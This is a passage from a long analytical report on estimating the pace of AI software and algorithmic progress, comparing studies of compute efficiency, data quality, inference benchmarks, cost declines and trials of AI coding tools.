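Ho and colleagues estimated β at 0.030 and the date coefficient for data at 0.038, which gives g = 0.038/0.030, or about 1.27 per year. The matching rate for parameters was close to zero. Together, the two rates imply that the compute needed halves about every 6.6 months. The researchers also refitted the formula many times to resampled data and got a median of 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

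Pooling the results of different versions of the formula gave a halving time of 7.5 months, rounded to about eight, for the compute needed to reach a given loss, with a range of roughly 2 to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, though the true factor could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 64.

The paper's best-known number, a 22,000-fold gain, comes from extending this trend. The records begin in 2012, but the calculation covers 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model whose training compute is known dates from 2014. Those nine years contain 14.4 halving times of 7.5 months, and doubling 14.4 times gives about 22,000. The result is very sensitive to the halving time, since eight months would give about 12,000-fold and 6.1 months about 210,000-fold.

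No comparison between models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. In a simpler check, the researchers took a model such as Megatron-LM and looked for later ones that matched its score with less compute. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for a second model, ALiBi. Over nine years, those rates would produce gains of about 600-fold and 90-fold. The check relies on a handful of models from a few recent years, so it doesn't refute the 22,000-fold figure, but it does show how much of that figure comes from the formula.

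Even if the 22,000-fold figure is right, software contributed less than physical training compute. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which is 58 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula represents software quality only by the date, so it treats all developers in a given year as equally good, apart from random error. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better algorithms than others and that each chooses how much compute and data to use based partly on the quality of its algorithms.

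If better laboratories also train on more data, their models do well for both reasons. The regression includes the amount of data but not the laboratory's quality, so it overestimates β. It therefore underestimates software progress, which is the date coefficient divided by β. If better laboratories use less data than their rivals, the regression underestimates β and overestimates progress.

Either pattern is plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both collecting data and designing algorithms, but a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a huge training run.

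Whitfill simulated the effect using the data set sizes and dates in the original study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent per year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

One piece of evidence suggests that the observational study overestimated progress. In experiments where researchers trained models of different sizes with the same algorithm, β was about 0.37. Whitfill compares this with about 0.04 in the observational study. If the whole gap came from selection, progress would be about nine times slower than the study found. A halving time of eight months would become six years, so the compute needed would fall by only about 1.12× per year, and chips would be improving faster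 than algorithms.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. Another explanation for the gap is that the low β may just reflect the range of models available. About 80 percent of the models with known compute lie between roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Ho and colleagues observe that in this range, formulas with small and large exponents predict curves of similar slope, so the two are hard to distinguish with their data. The ninefold correction is best taken as a sign of how far off the estimate could be.

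### Comparing models that share a recipe

Later researchers tried to avoid the problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. Models soon reach top marks on most tests, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a measure of capability that would last. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between the two. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a later version of this scale.

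They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation includes four models of different sizes that Meta built with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168.

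Among models that were the most capable at release, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× per year. Among models with the highest b at each date, meaning those that got the most out of their compute, the compute needed fell faster, by about 9× per year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

The range is wide mainly because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The estimated annual gain for the most capable models is 5× and 4× using the first two LLaMA generations, and 20× using LLaMA 3.1. The researchers trust the last figure less but found no good reason to exclude it. Using models that share a recipe addresses much of Whitfill's objection, but it makes an estimate for the whole industry depend on twelve models from one company.

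### How fast followers catch up

Another approach, which doesn't rely on formulas, is to measure how soon someone matches an existing model with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. It used capability scores from the Intelligence Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score level, it fitted a line through all the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had.

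In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the median line fell by 16× per year, and a weighted average of the lines by 57×. The difference comes largely from the line for a score of 45, which is based on six models released within seven months and implies a gain of nearly 30,000× per year. Without that line, the weighted average would be about 25×. The median is the safer number, and even the analysis's overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

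Annualizing short gaps causes much of this instability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold reduction would become a reduction of more than 200 million times (5¹²).

In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI found that this kind of estimate could also change about tenfold depending on whether the performance threshold was easy or hard. Early models could have reached an easy threshold with a little more compute, so software seems to have added little. But no realistic amount of compute would have got them to a hard threshold, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to software.

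Catch-up should be faster than the progress of the best models, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. A follower's efficiency can therefore improve greatly without reducing the compute needed to build the first model with a new capability.

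Readers of the catch-up post raised two further reasons why catch-up may look faster than it is. Newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests. Many are also reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

### What prices add

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on various models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then used a regression to estimate the yearly change in price at a fixed score.

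Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 per year on competition mathematics. The fall on software repair tasks was similar, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points and is statistically compatible with no fall.

Some of the decline came from thinner profit margins and some from better chips. To exclude changes in margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and serve, so competition should keep prices near cost. Prices for these models fell by about 4.6× per year on the science questions and 4.7× on mathematics. To exclude hardware improvements, the researchers divided these rates by 1.43, based on an older estimate that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year. They attribute the remaining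 decline of about 3× per year to software.

Neither correction is exact. For most of that period, new chips' performance per dollar improved much faster than 1.43×. If the chips that served these models had improved by 2× per year, software would account for only 2.3×. The true figure is probably in between, because companies keep older chips in service.

The result also depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the estimated hardware-adjusted price of a given science score rose slightly, with an interval that includes both a rise and a fall. The researchers attribute this to many developers aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed.

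The price of answering questions also differs from the compute used for training. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, which makes it cheaper to run and saves users money but may use more training compute. The similarity between the 3× here and the 2.8× for pre-training therefore doesn't confirm either figure.

*The Price of Progress* finds that, with cost held constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast among the best-value models. The cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3× to 18× per year, depending on the benchmark.

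### Where the estimates stand

Anson Ho, lead author of two of these studies, reviewed the field for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Estimates of pre-training progress ranged from about 1.1× to 300× per year, including error bars. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and Whitfill's objection potentially devastating to the 2024 paper.

Ho still believes that software improves severalfold each year, because different methods support this and individual cases are consistent with it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies an improvement of 2× to 5× per year. Ho's best guess, including later training stages, is about 10× per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×.

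| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips | Peak performance, in dollars | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, most capable models | Training compute for a given capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, most efficient models | Training compute for a given capability | 9× | 3–40× |
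| MIRI, catch-up | Training compute to match an earlier score | 16× or 57× | 2–200× |
| *The Price of Progress*, open-weight models | Dollars to run the science benchmark at a given score, after hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's review | Training compute for a given capability | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are not all of the same kind. Some are confidence intervals, while those for catch-up and for Ho's review are personal judgments.

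Much of the variation comes from differences in what the estimates cover. The 2024 study stops in 2023 and leaves out everything after pre-training, so it misses reasoning models. The catch-up figures include gains from copying a leader. Ho's 10× estimate is higher than most because it is meant to cover all stages of training, for which very little public data exists.

### What the records can identify

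Sales and price records can show what companies bought, when they switched to a new chip, and how much the cost of a given result fell. They are much weaker evidence of why it fell, because compute and software improved together.

*A Rosetta Stone* reports that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units per year. If their training compute grew 5× per year, it contributed k × ln 5 units, and we assume software supplied the rest. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.32 units and software for 0.23, which means a software gain of about 3× per year. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for 0.19 units and software for 0.36, and the gain is about 20×. Both values of k fit the rise in capability equally well, and data on more models that follow the same two trends would not show which is right.

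The records also include no one using 2014 methods with 2023 amounts of compute, so they can't directly show how much newer methods helped at that scale. They can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data either. Most of the formulas assume that an improvement helps equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues find that software may have improved less than hardware for very small training runs.

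Software is probably improving faster than hardware. Most central estimates put software progress at about 3× to 10× per year, against 1.49× for chip price-performance. But the low end of the 2024 study's range is almost the same as the chip rate, and Whitfill's largest correction would put software progress below it. Training compute has grown faster than several of the software estimates, but mainly because companies spent more on it.

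None of these records measures the development process separately.

Whitfill suggests two ways to get a cleaner answer. One is to find events, perhaps a late delivery of chips, that changed a laboratory's supply of compute without changing its algorithms. The other is to run experiments in which researchers set how much compute each algorithm gets.

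## Experiments that hold one part of the system fixed

Researchers can train models with an old method and a new one on the same data, or run new code on an unchanged chip, and attribute any difference in results to the one thing that changed. Few can afford to repeat a large training run just to measure an old method, so nearly all of the training experiments are small. Their results apply to leading models only if the gains carry over to larger runs.

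### Matching a 2012 image network

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute it took to train newer networks to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks from public code until each reached that score. To calculate the compute used, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

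The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× per year. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period, or 1.4× per year. Most of the software gain came from needing fewer passes over the training data. EfficientNet, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations in each. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took about 2.6 times as many operations.

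The result depends on how each network was trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule for every network except AlexNet, which alone often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But the newer networks were designed for much higher accuracy, and tuning them for AlexNet's score could have raised their measured efficiency further.

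The rate also differed between tasks. In translation, the transformer matched the score of a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, an efficiency gain of about 3.9× per year. Hernandez and Brown had few such cases, all from areas that had attracted heavy investment and were already known for fast progress.

Counting FLOP leaves out other savings. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training a network to a higher accuracy standard fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The FLOP needed to reach that standard had fallen only about tenfold since 2015. Faster chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips also lowered the cost.

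### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran similar experiments on language models to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical records.

The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see how much it matters. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, retrained the model, and compared the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Moving the step that rescales numbers between layers to an earlier point saved the most compute, a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple calculation inside each layer) saved a factor of 1.17. Changes to the schedule of training steps made a difference of less than 5 percent.

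The combined gains were smaller than the product of the gains measured separately. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before transformers, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. For four changes made since the original transformer, multiplication predicted a gain of 3.55 times, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times.

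Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a Model T engine, which would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Likewise, an experiment that swaps one old component into a modern transformer measures the mismatch as well as the improvement. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the combined gains are 7.9× and 1.33× when estimated from curves fitted to many training runs, but 5.9× and 2.7× when estimated from individual runs.

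Multiplying the gains announced in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate progress. The individual gains may also be too high, since Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a technique usually reported larger gains than later papers that tested it.

They used estimates from other studies for some innovations they did not test themselves: 2× for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, 3× for better data sets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total to about 76×, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

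### Gains that grow with the training run

Much of the missing gain may come from improvements whose benefit depends on scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million, in a range of sizes. They assumed that 1.9 units of prediction error were unavoidable and measured how quickly the rest fell as compute C increased. For the LSTM, it fell in proportion to C^(−0.067). The exponent was −0.089 for a transformer like the 2017 original and −0.093 for the modern version.

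By the earlier formula for f(C), the inventions that separate the two transformers help by about the same factor at every scale, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 1.8× for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between model size and data. Developers had followed advice from 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla study, named after its model, showed that they should have spent more of it on training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from a published formula instead of running new experiments.

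They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a gain of 352×, the better balance for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× per year since 2012. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of it depends on compute scale. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a 2025 budget, the same inventions give a gain of 6,930×, about twice as much.

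At the smallest scale studied, training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, software progress was slower than hardware progress. Software gave roughly 20× in ten years, whereas Moore's law would give about 32×. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) adds an estimate for 10¹⁸ FLOP from the same experiments.

| Training compute | Software gain, 2012–2023 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20× | 1.3× |
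| 10¹⁸ FLOP | about 155× | 1.6× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 3,360× | 2.1× |

By these figures, someone training tiny models gained more from chips than from algorithms, while a leading company gained more from algorithms. But a company got the larger gain from algorithms only if it could pay for the larger training run.

The last row is much less certain than the first. The largest transformer runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curve extends almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even with the curve held to the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 percent smaller or larger would move the total to anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. An earlier study on speech also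 found that transformers improve faster with scale, but one on translation found little difference between designs.

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models share the same design, but each trains with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its growth rate against them is zero.

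Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63 percent figure is how fast the gap grows between the compute an LSTM would need and the compute these models use. A company that already uses transformers saves no additional compute as that gap grows. To find out whether its methods are still improving, it has to compare them with its own recent methods.

### Better data and better model recipes

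Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments on data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they paired old models with new data and new models with old data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, which specifies the model's design and training settings, and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program trained to recognize useful text.

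Patel and Han trained combinations of these with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by how well they predict text.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute (1.51× per year), and six years of better model recipes were equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase (1.24× per year). If these gains multiplied, the total would be about 44×. When Patel and Han changed both at once, the total gain was about 15× (1.57× per year), only slightly more than from data alone.

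This can be reconciled with another of their results, that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. In a grid of all the combinations, a fixed effect for the recipe plus a fixed effect for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute, because the compute value of a point depends on how steeply scores rise with compute, and that can differ between combinations. Some of the mismatch may also be noise, since the grid used only one training run per combination.

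In these small runs, software did not clearly improve faster than hardware. Data and model recipes together improved by 1.57× per year, compared with 1.49× for chip price-performance, and the error ranges overlap. Data alone improved at about the same rate as chips, and model recipes improved more slowly.

Patel and Han expect some of this to change with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with a bigger and less selective collection. Many changes to model recipes exist mainly to stop large runs from failing, by preventing numerical instabilities or reducing the memory that training needs. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly tests those benefits. The study also leaves out later training stages, text generated by other models, and newly commissioned expert data.

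Which data is better also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older pages from Reddit. Patel and Han suggest that much of the Pile doesn't help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might be different on a programming test.

Gundlach also questions how much of the gain comes from the text itself. GPT-2's developers trained it many times over on a small collection, while later teams used more text with fewer repeats. Some of the gain attributed to better data may therefore come from how teams used it. For a collection of fixed size, Gundlach estimates that better quality produced a 2× to 4× gain over the period.

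### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, holds the data and the chips fixed. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with up to 124 million active parameters, until it predicts a standard collection of web text to a set accuracy. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. Each record comes with its code and training curves, so later contestants can build on it.

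Gundlach estimates that training became about 30 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, an average of 1.61× per year. This is close to the 1.58× per year that the earlier experiments implied for models of about this size.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the competition ran for roughly two years. Gundlach gets seven years by treating its starting point, a 2024 reproduction of GPT-2, as if it represented 2019 methods. Over two years, the same gain would be more than 5× per year, but that figure would be misleading too, because contestants could quickly add techniques that others had developed since 2019. The speedrun rate implies a gain of 6.8× from 2019 to 2023, the only years that both estimates cover, while the earlier experiments imply 2.9×. Gundlach suspects that some of the winning tricks work only for this benchmark or at this size.

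The records also help show whether FLOP are a good measure of training time. A program can finish sooner by doing fewer operations or by doing the same operations faster. Gundlach used AI coding tools to estimate each record's FLOP and found that nearly all the time saved came from fewer operations, while everything else contributed a factor of about 1.1. But the starting code was already highly optimized, so earlier programmers may have gained much more from making the same operations run faster.

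### New code on the same chips

Engineers can make serving much faster without changing the model. The standard tests are called MLPerf, and MLCommons, a consortium of companies and research groups, publishes the results. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), the serving tests measure how quickly systems run AI models, and their design allows very different chips to be compared. Companies run a given model on their own systems and submit the results, many of them in successive rounds. Comparing two rounds on the same chips therefore shows how much the serving software improved.

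NVIDIA compared its GB300 system's results from its debut in September 2025 with those from the next round, published in April 2026. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer each one quickly. In the offline test, the system can process the requests in whatever order is most efficient.

| Model and test | Tokens per second per chip, 2025 | Tokens per second per chip, 2026 | Speedup |
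|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

NVIDIA attributes the DeepSeek-R1 gains to using faster low-level programs, merging several of them into one, and sharing requests more evenly among the chips.

The cloud company Nebius produced the record DeepSeek-R1 server result, and Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* lists the entries that MLCommons verified. The 8,064 figure matches an entry with 8 chips, while the 2025 baseline used a full rack of 72. Nebius also entered a full rack, which produced 575,580 tokens per second, or 7,994 per chip. Comparing the two racks gives a server gain of 2.75×, which supports the headline figure. The same comparison lowers the offline gain from 1.68× to 1.60×.

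Other comparisons keep the date fixed and change the chip. In the September 2025 round, the GB300 beat its predecessor, the GB200, by 25 percent per chip on the DeepSeek-R1 server test and by 45 percent offline. In training, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports an advantage of up to 1.6× for the GB300 with the same number of chips. On the DeepSeek-R1 server test, about six months of software work brought a much larger gain than the new chip did.

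The order reversed in September 2026, when hardware brought the larger reported gain. NVIDIA reports that new software raised speed to as much as 1.6 times that of the April round, while its next system, Vera Rubin, was up to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300. Both figures are best cases and may come from different tests.

#### Why best cases should not become annual rates

If improvement continued at the same rate for a full year, the 2.77× gain over about six months would become 7.7×, and the smallest gain in the table, 1.21×, would become 1.5×. Both gains were measured on the same chips with the same company's software over the same period, so the choice of test alone changes the annual rate about fivefold.

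The largest gain also probably reflects unusual timing. DeepSeek-R1 and the GB300 both first appeared in MLPerf in 2025, so engineers had had little time to optimize the code for either. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, gained less. On the older GB200, Nebius improved on the previous round's best Llama results by 6.7 percent offline and 14.2 percent in the server test. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports a best gain of 1.18× for Intel on unchanged hardware. It also notes that each chipmaker highlights the tests that suit its own products.

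This kind of progress also has limits. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its peak speed and that a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that optimization might make a hastily written first version 20 times faster, and that a further threefold speedup might still be possible many months later. The work begins again with each new chip or model, so a company could see a large gain after every launch without its software steadily approaching a distant limit.

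#### Testing every night

Serving code changes so often that Chen and colleagues rerun their InferenceMAX benchmark every night. Comparing chips tested on different dates can therefore be misleading. In the DeepSeek-R1 results, there is a 3.5-fold difference per chip on the server test between a GB200 tested in September 2025 and a GB300 tested in April 2026. With software of the same date, the chips differ by a factor of only 1.25. Newer software accounts for the remaining factor of 2.77.

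InferenceMAX also measures more than one speed for each chip. A system can group many users' requests, which produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer, or it can serve a few users quickly at a higher cost per token. Chen and colleagues therefore test many group sizes and plot the highest total output available at each speed per user. A software update may improve only one end of that curve, in which case a single improvement rate would be wrong for some users.

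Even nightly tests depend on agreed rules. NVIDIA's early entries included a warm-up period before the timing began, but AMD had not realized that this was allowed. The organizers temporarily banned warm-ups and made the DeepSeek test longer so that slow starts would affect the results less.

### Two accounts of the falling cost of GPT-2

The experiments so far measure one part at a time. Explaining a fall in cost requires combining the parts, and the categories can easily overlap. For example, two people have divided up the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 differently.

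Byrnes starts from nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat matches its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× per year. Byrnes suggests this division:

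6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (data) = 600.

The hardware factor comes from an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year. The other three factors are rough guesses that make the product come out right, and Byrnes presents them only to check that the story is plausible.

Gundlach looks at an earlier reproduction by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024, and takes $50,000 as the original cost. The fall is about 74-fold in five years, or 2.4× per year. Gundlach divides it by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for using fewer FLOP, mainly through better data and fewer repeats. The remainder is

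50,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 3 ÷ 672 ≈ 2.5,

which represents operations running closer to the chips' peak speed, along with other savings that a count of FLOP misses. Gundlach's text gives this remainder as 2.25×, but that requires a hardware factor of 11, the figure in the post's appendix.

| Part of the fall in cost | Byrnes, 2019–2026 | Gundlach, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6× | 10× |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | included in the next row |
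| Data and its use | 8× | 3× |
| Optimization and other savings | 2.5× | 2.5× (remainder) |
| Total | 600× | about 74× |

Both totals imply that costs fell by about 2.4× or 2.5× per year, but their breakdowns differ. Gundlach credits hardware with a larger gain in five years than Byrnes does in seven. Combining Gundlach's 10× for hardware with Byrnes's figures for everything else would give 1,000×, which is more than the total fall in cost.

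One likely reason for the difference is number formats. Gundlach's hardware factor uses a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, about twice its peak in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If the 2024 run used 16-bit numbers, the hardware gain would be about 5.5× and the remainder would rise from 2.5× to 4.5×. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes through GPT-2's data could each be wrong by a factor of four. Any such error changes the remainder, so the match between the 2.5× remainder and Byrnes's 2.5× for optimization doesn't confirm either number.

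#### How the same gain gets counted twice

In an example from Byrnes, a company trains at 60 percent of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them lowers that share to 40 percent. Its engineers then rewrite the code and bring the share back to 60 percent. This makes the enlarged system 1.5 times as fast, which they could reasonably call a software gain.

Suppose the company doubled its chips from 1,000 to 2,000 and ran them at 60 percent of peak both before and after. Its useful computing also doubled, from the equivalent of 600 chips at full speed to 1,200. The new chips alone raised it only from 600 to 800, a factor of 1.33, and the new code then raised it by 1.5×. The total increase can be written as 2 × 1 (twice the chips at the same percentage of peak) or as 1.33 × 1.5. Multiplying the 2× from new chips by the 1.5× from new code gives 3×, which is too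 high because it counts the engineers' work twice.

Low-precision formats cause the same problem because they need support from both hardware and software. If the hardware trend already includes a chip's peak 4-bit speed, the saving from using it can't also count as algorithmic progress.

Byrnes uses this reasoning to challenge Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× per year. That rate would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes thinks Amodei's view implies at least 3,000× even if progress was slower at first, and considers that implausible for algorithms alone. Byrnes's own account of GPT-2 attributes 100×, or 1.9× per year, to algorithms, optimization and data together. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes optimization work that is also counted in the growth of compute.

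Amodei's wording partly supports this suspicion, since he counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware among the improvements. But he was guessing at the current rate, and had cited a lower figure of 1.68× per year from a 2020 paper. He also has access to private results, while Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience training language models.

The GPT-2 accounts can't settle the dispute because GPT-2 is small by today's standards. If software gains grow with scale, leading companies may have seen much faster progress than anyone reproducing GPT-2 would. Byrnes would object to calling all of that algorithmic progress, since much of it would be the growing benefit of switching to transformers years ago. In either case, a forecaster would need to know which improvements Amodei's 4× includes before multiplying it by the growth in training compute, to avoid counting some of them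 twice.

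## Trials and workplace data on the development process

Neither account of GPT-2's falling cost includes the pay of the people who wrote and tested the code. AI tools have taken over part of that work since 2022, and researchers have tried to measure how much they speed it up.

Most of these studies count units that developers already record. A *commit* is a saved set of related code changes. A *pull request* is a proposal to add changes to a project, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. A *release* is a packaged version of the program for users. Of the three counts, the number of releases is the closest measure of finished work, but AI has raised it the least.

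### How quickly AI tools spread

AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in 2024 and 50 percent by the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). By April 2026, Google put the share at 75 percent, all of it approved by engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a steeper rise at the company. Its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Anthropic introduced the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The rise took 15 months, about as long as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took to go from nothing to 79 percent of spending on AI chips.

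The share of new US code relying on AI rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in early 2025, according to a study in *Science* summarized in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Adoption has been slower elsewhere, with a share of 12 percent in China.

Surveys give higher figures because they count people instead of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites two. DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, put adoption at 90 percent in its 2025 report, and more than 70 percent of developers in a 2026 Stack Overflow survey reported using AI every day.

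Use can keep growing long after people first adopt a tool. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company also replaced tools quickly. It dropped Cursor, an earlier tool, in February 2026, about a year after its Cursor usage records began, and soon began adding its own agents.

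### Randomized trials

Early trials of AI coding tools gave conflicting results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of 4,867 developers in total at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an assistant that suggested the next piece of code. Developers with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

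METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20 percent, according to the study's abstract, quoted in the Language Log post *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

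The results of the company trials and the METR study could both be right. The company trials counted finished tasks across large workforces, while METR timed people who already knew a mature project well and had less to gain from an assistant. Both tested tools that are now out of date.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4 percent less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown.

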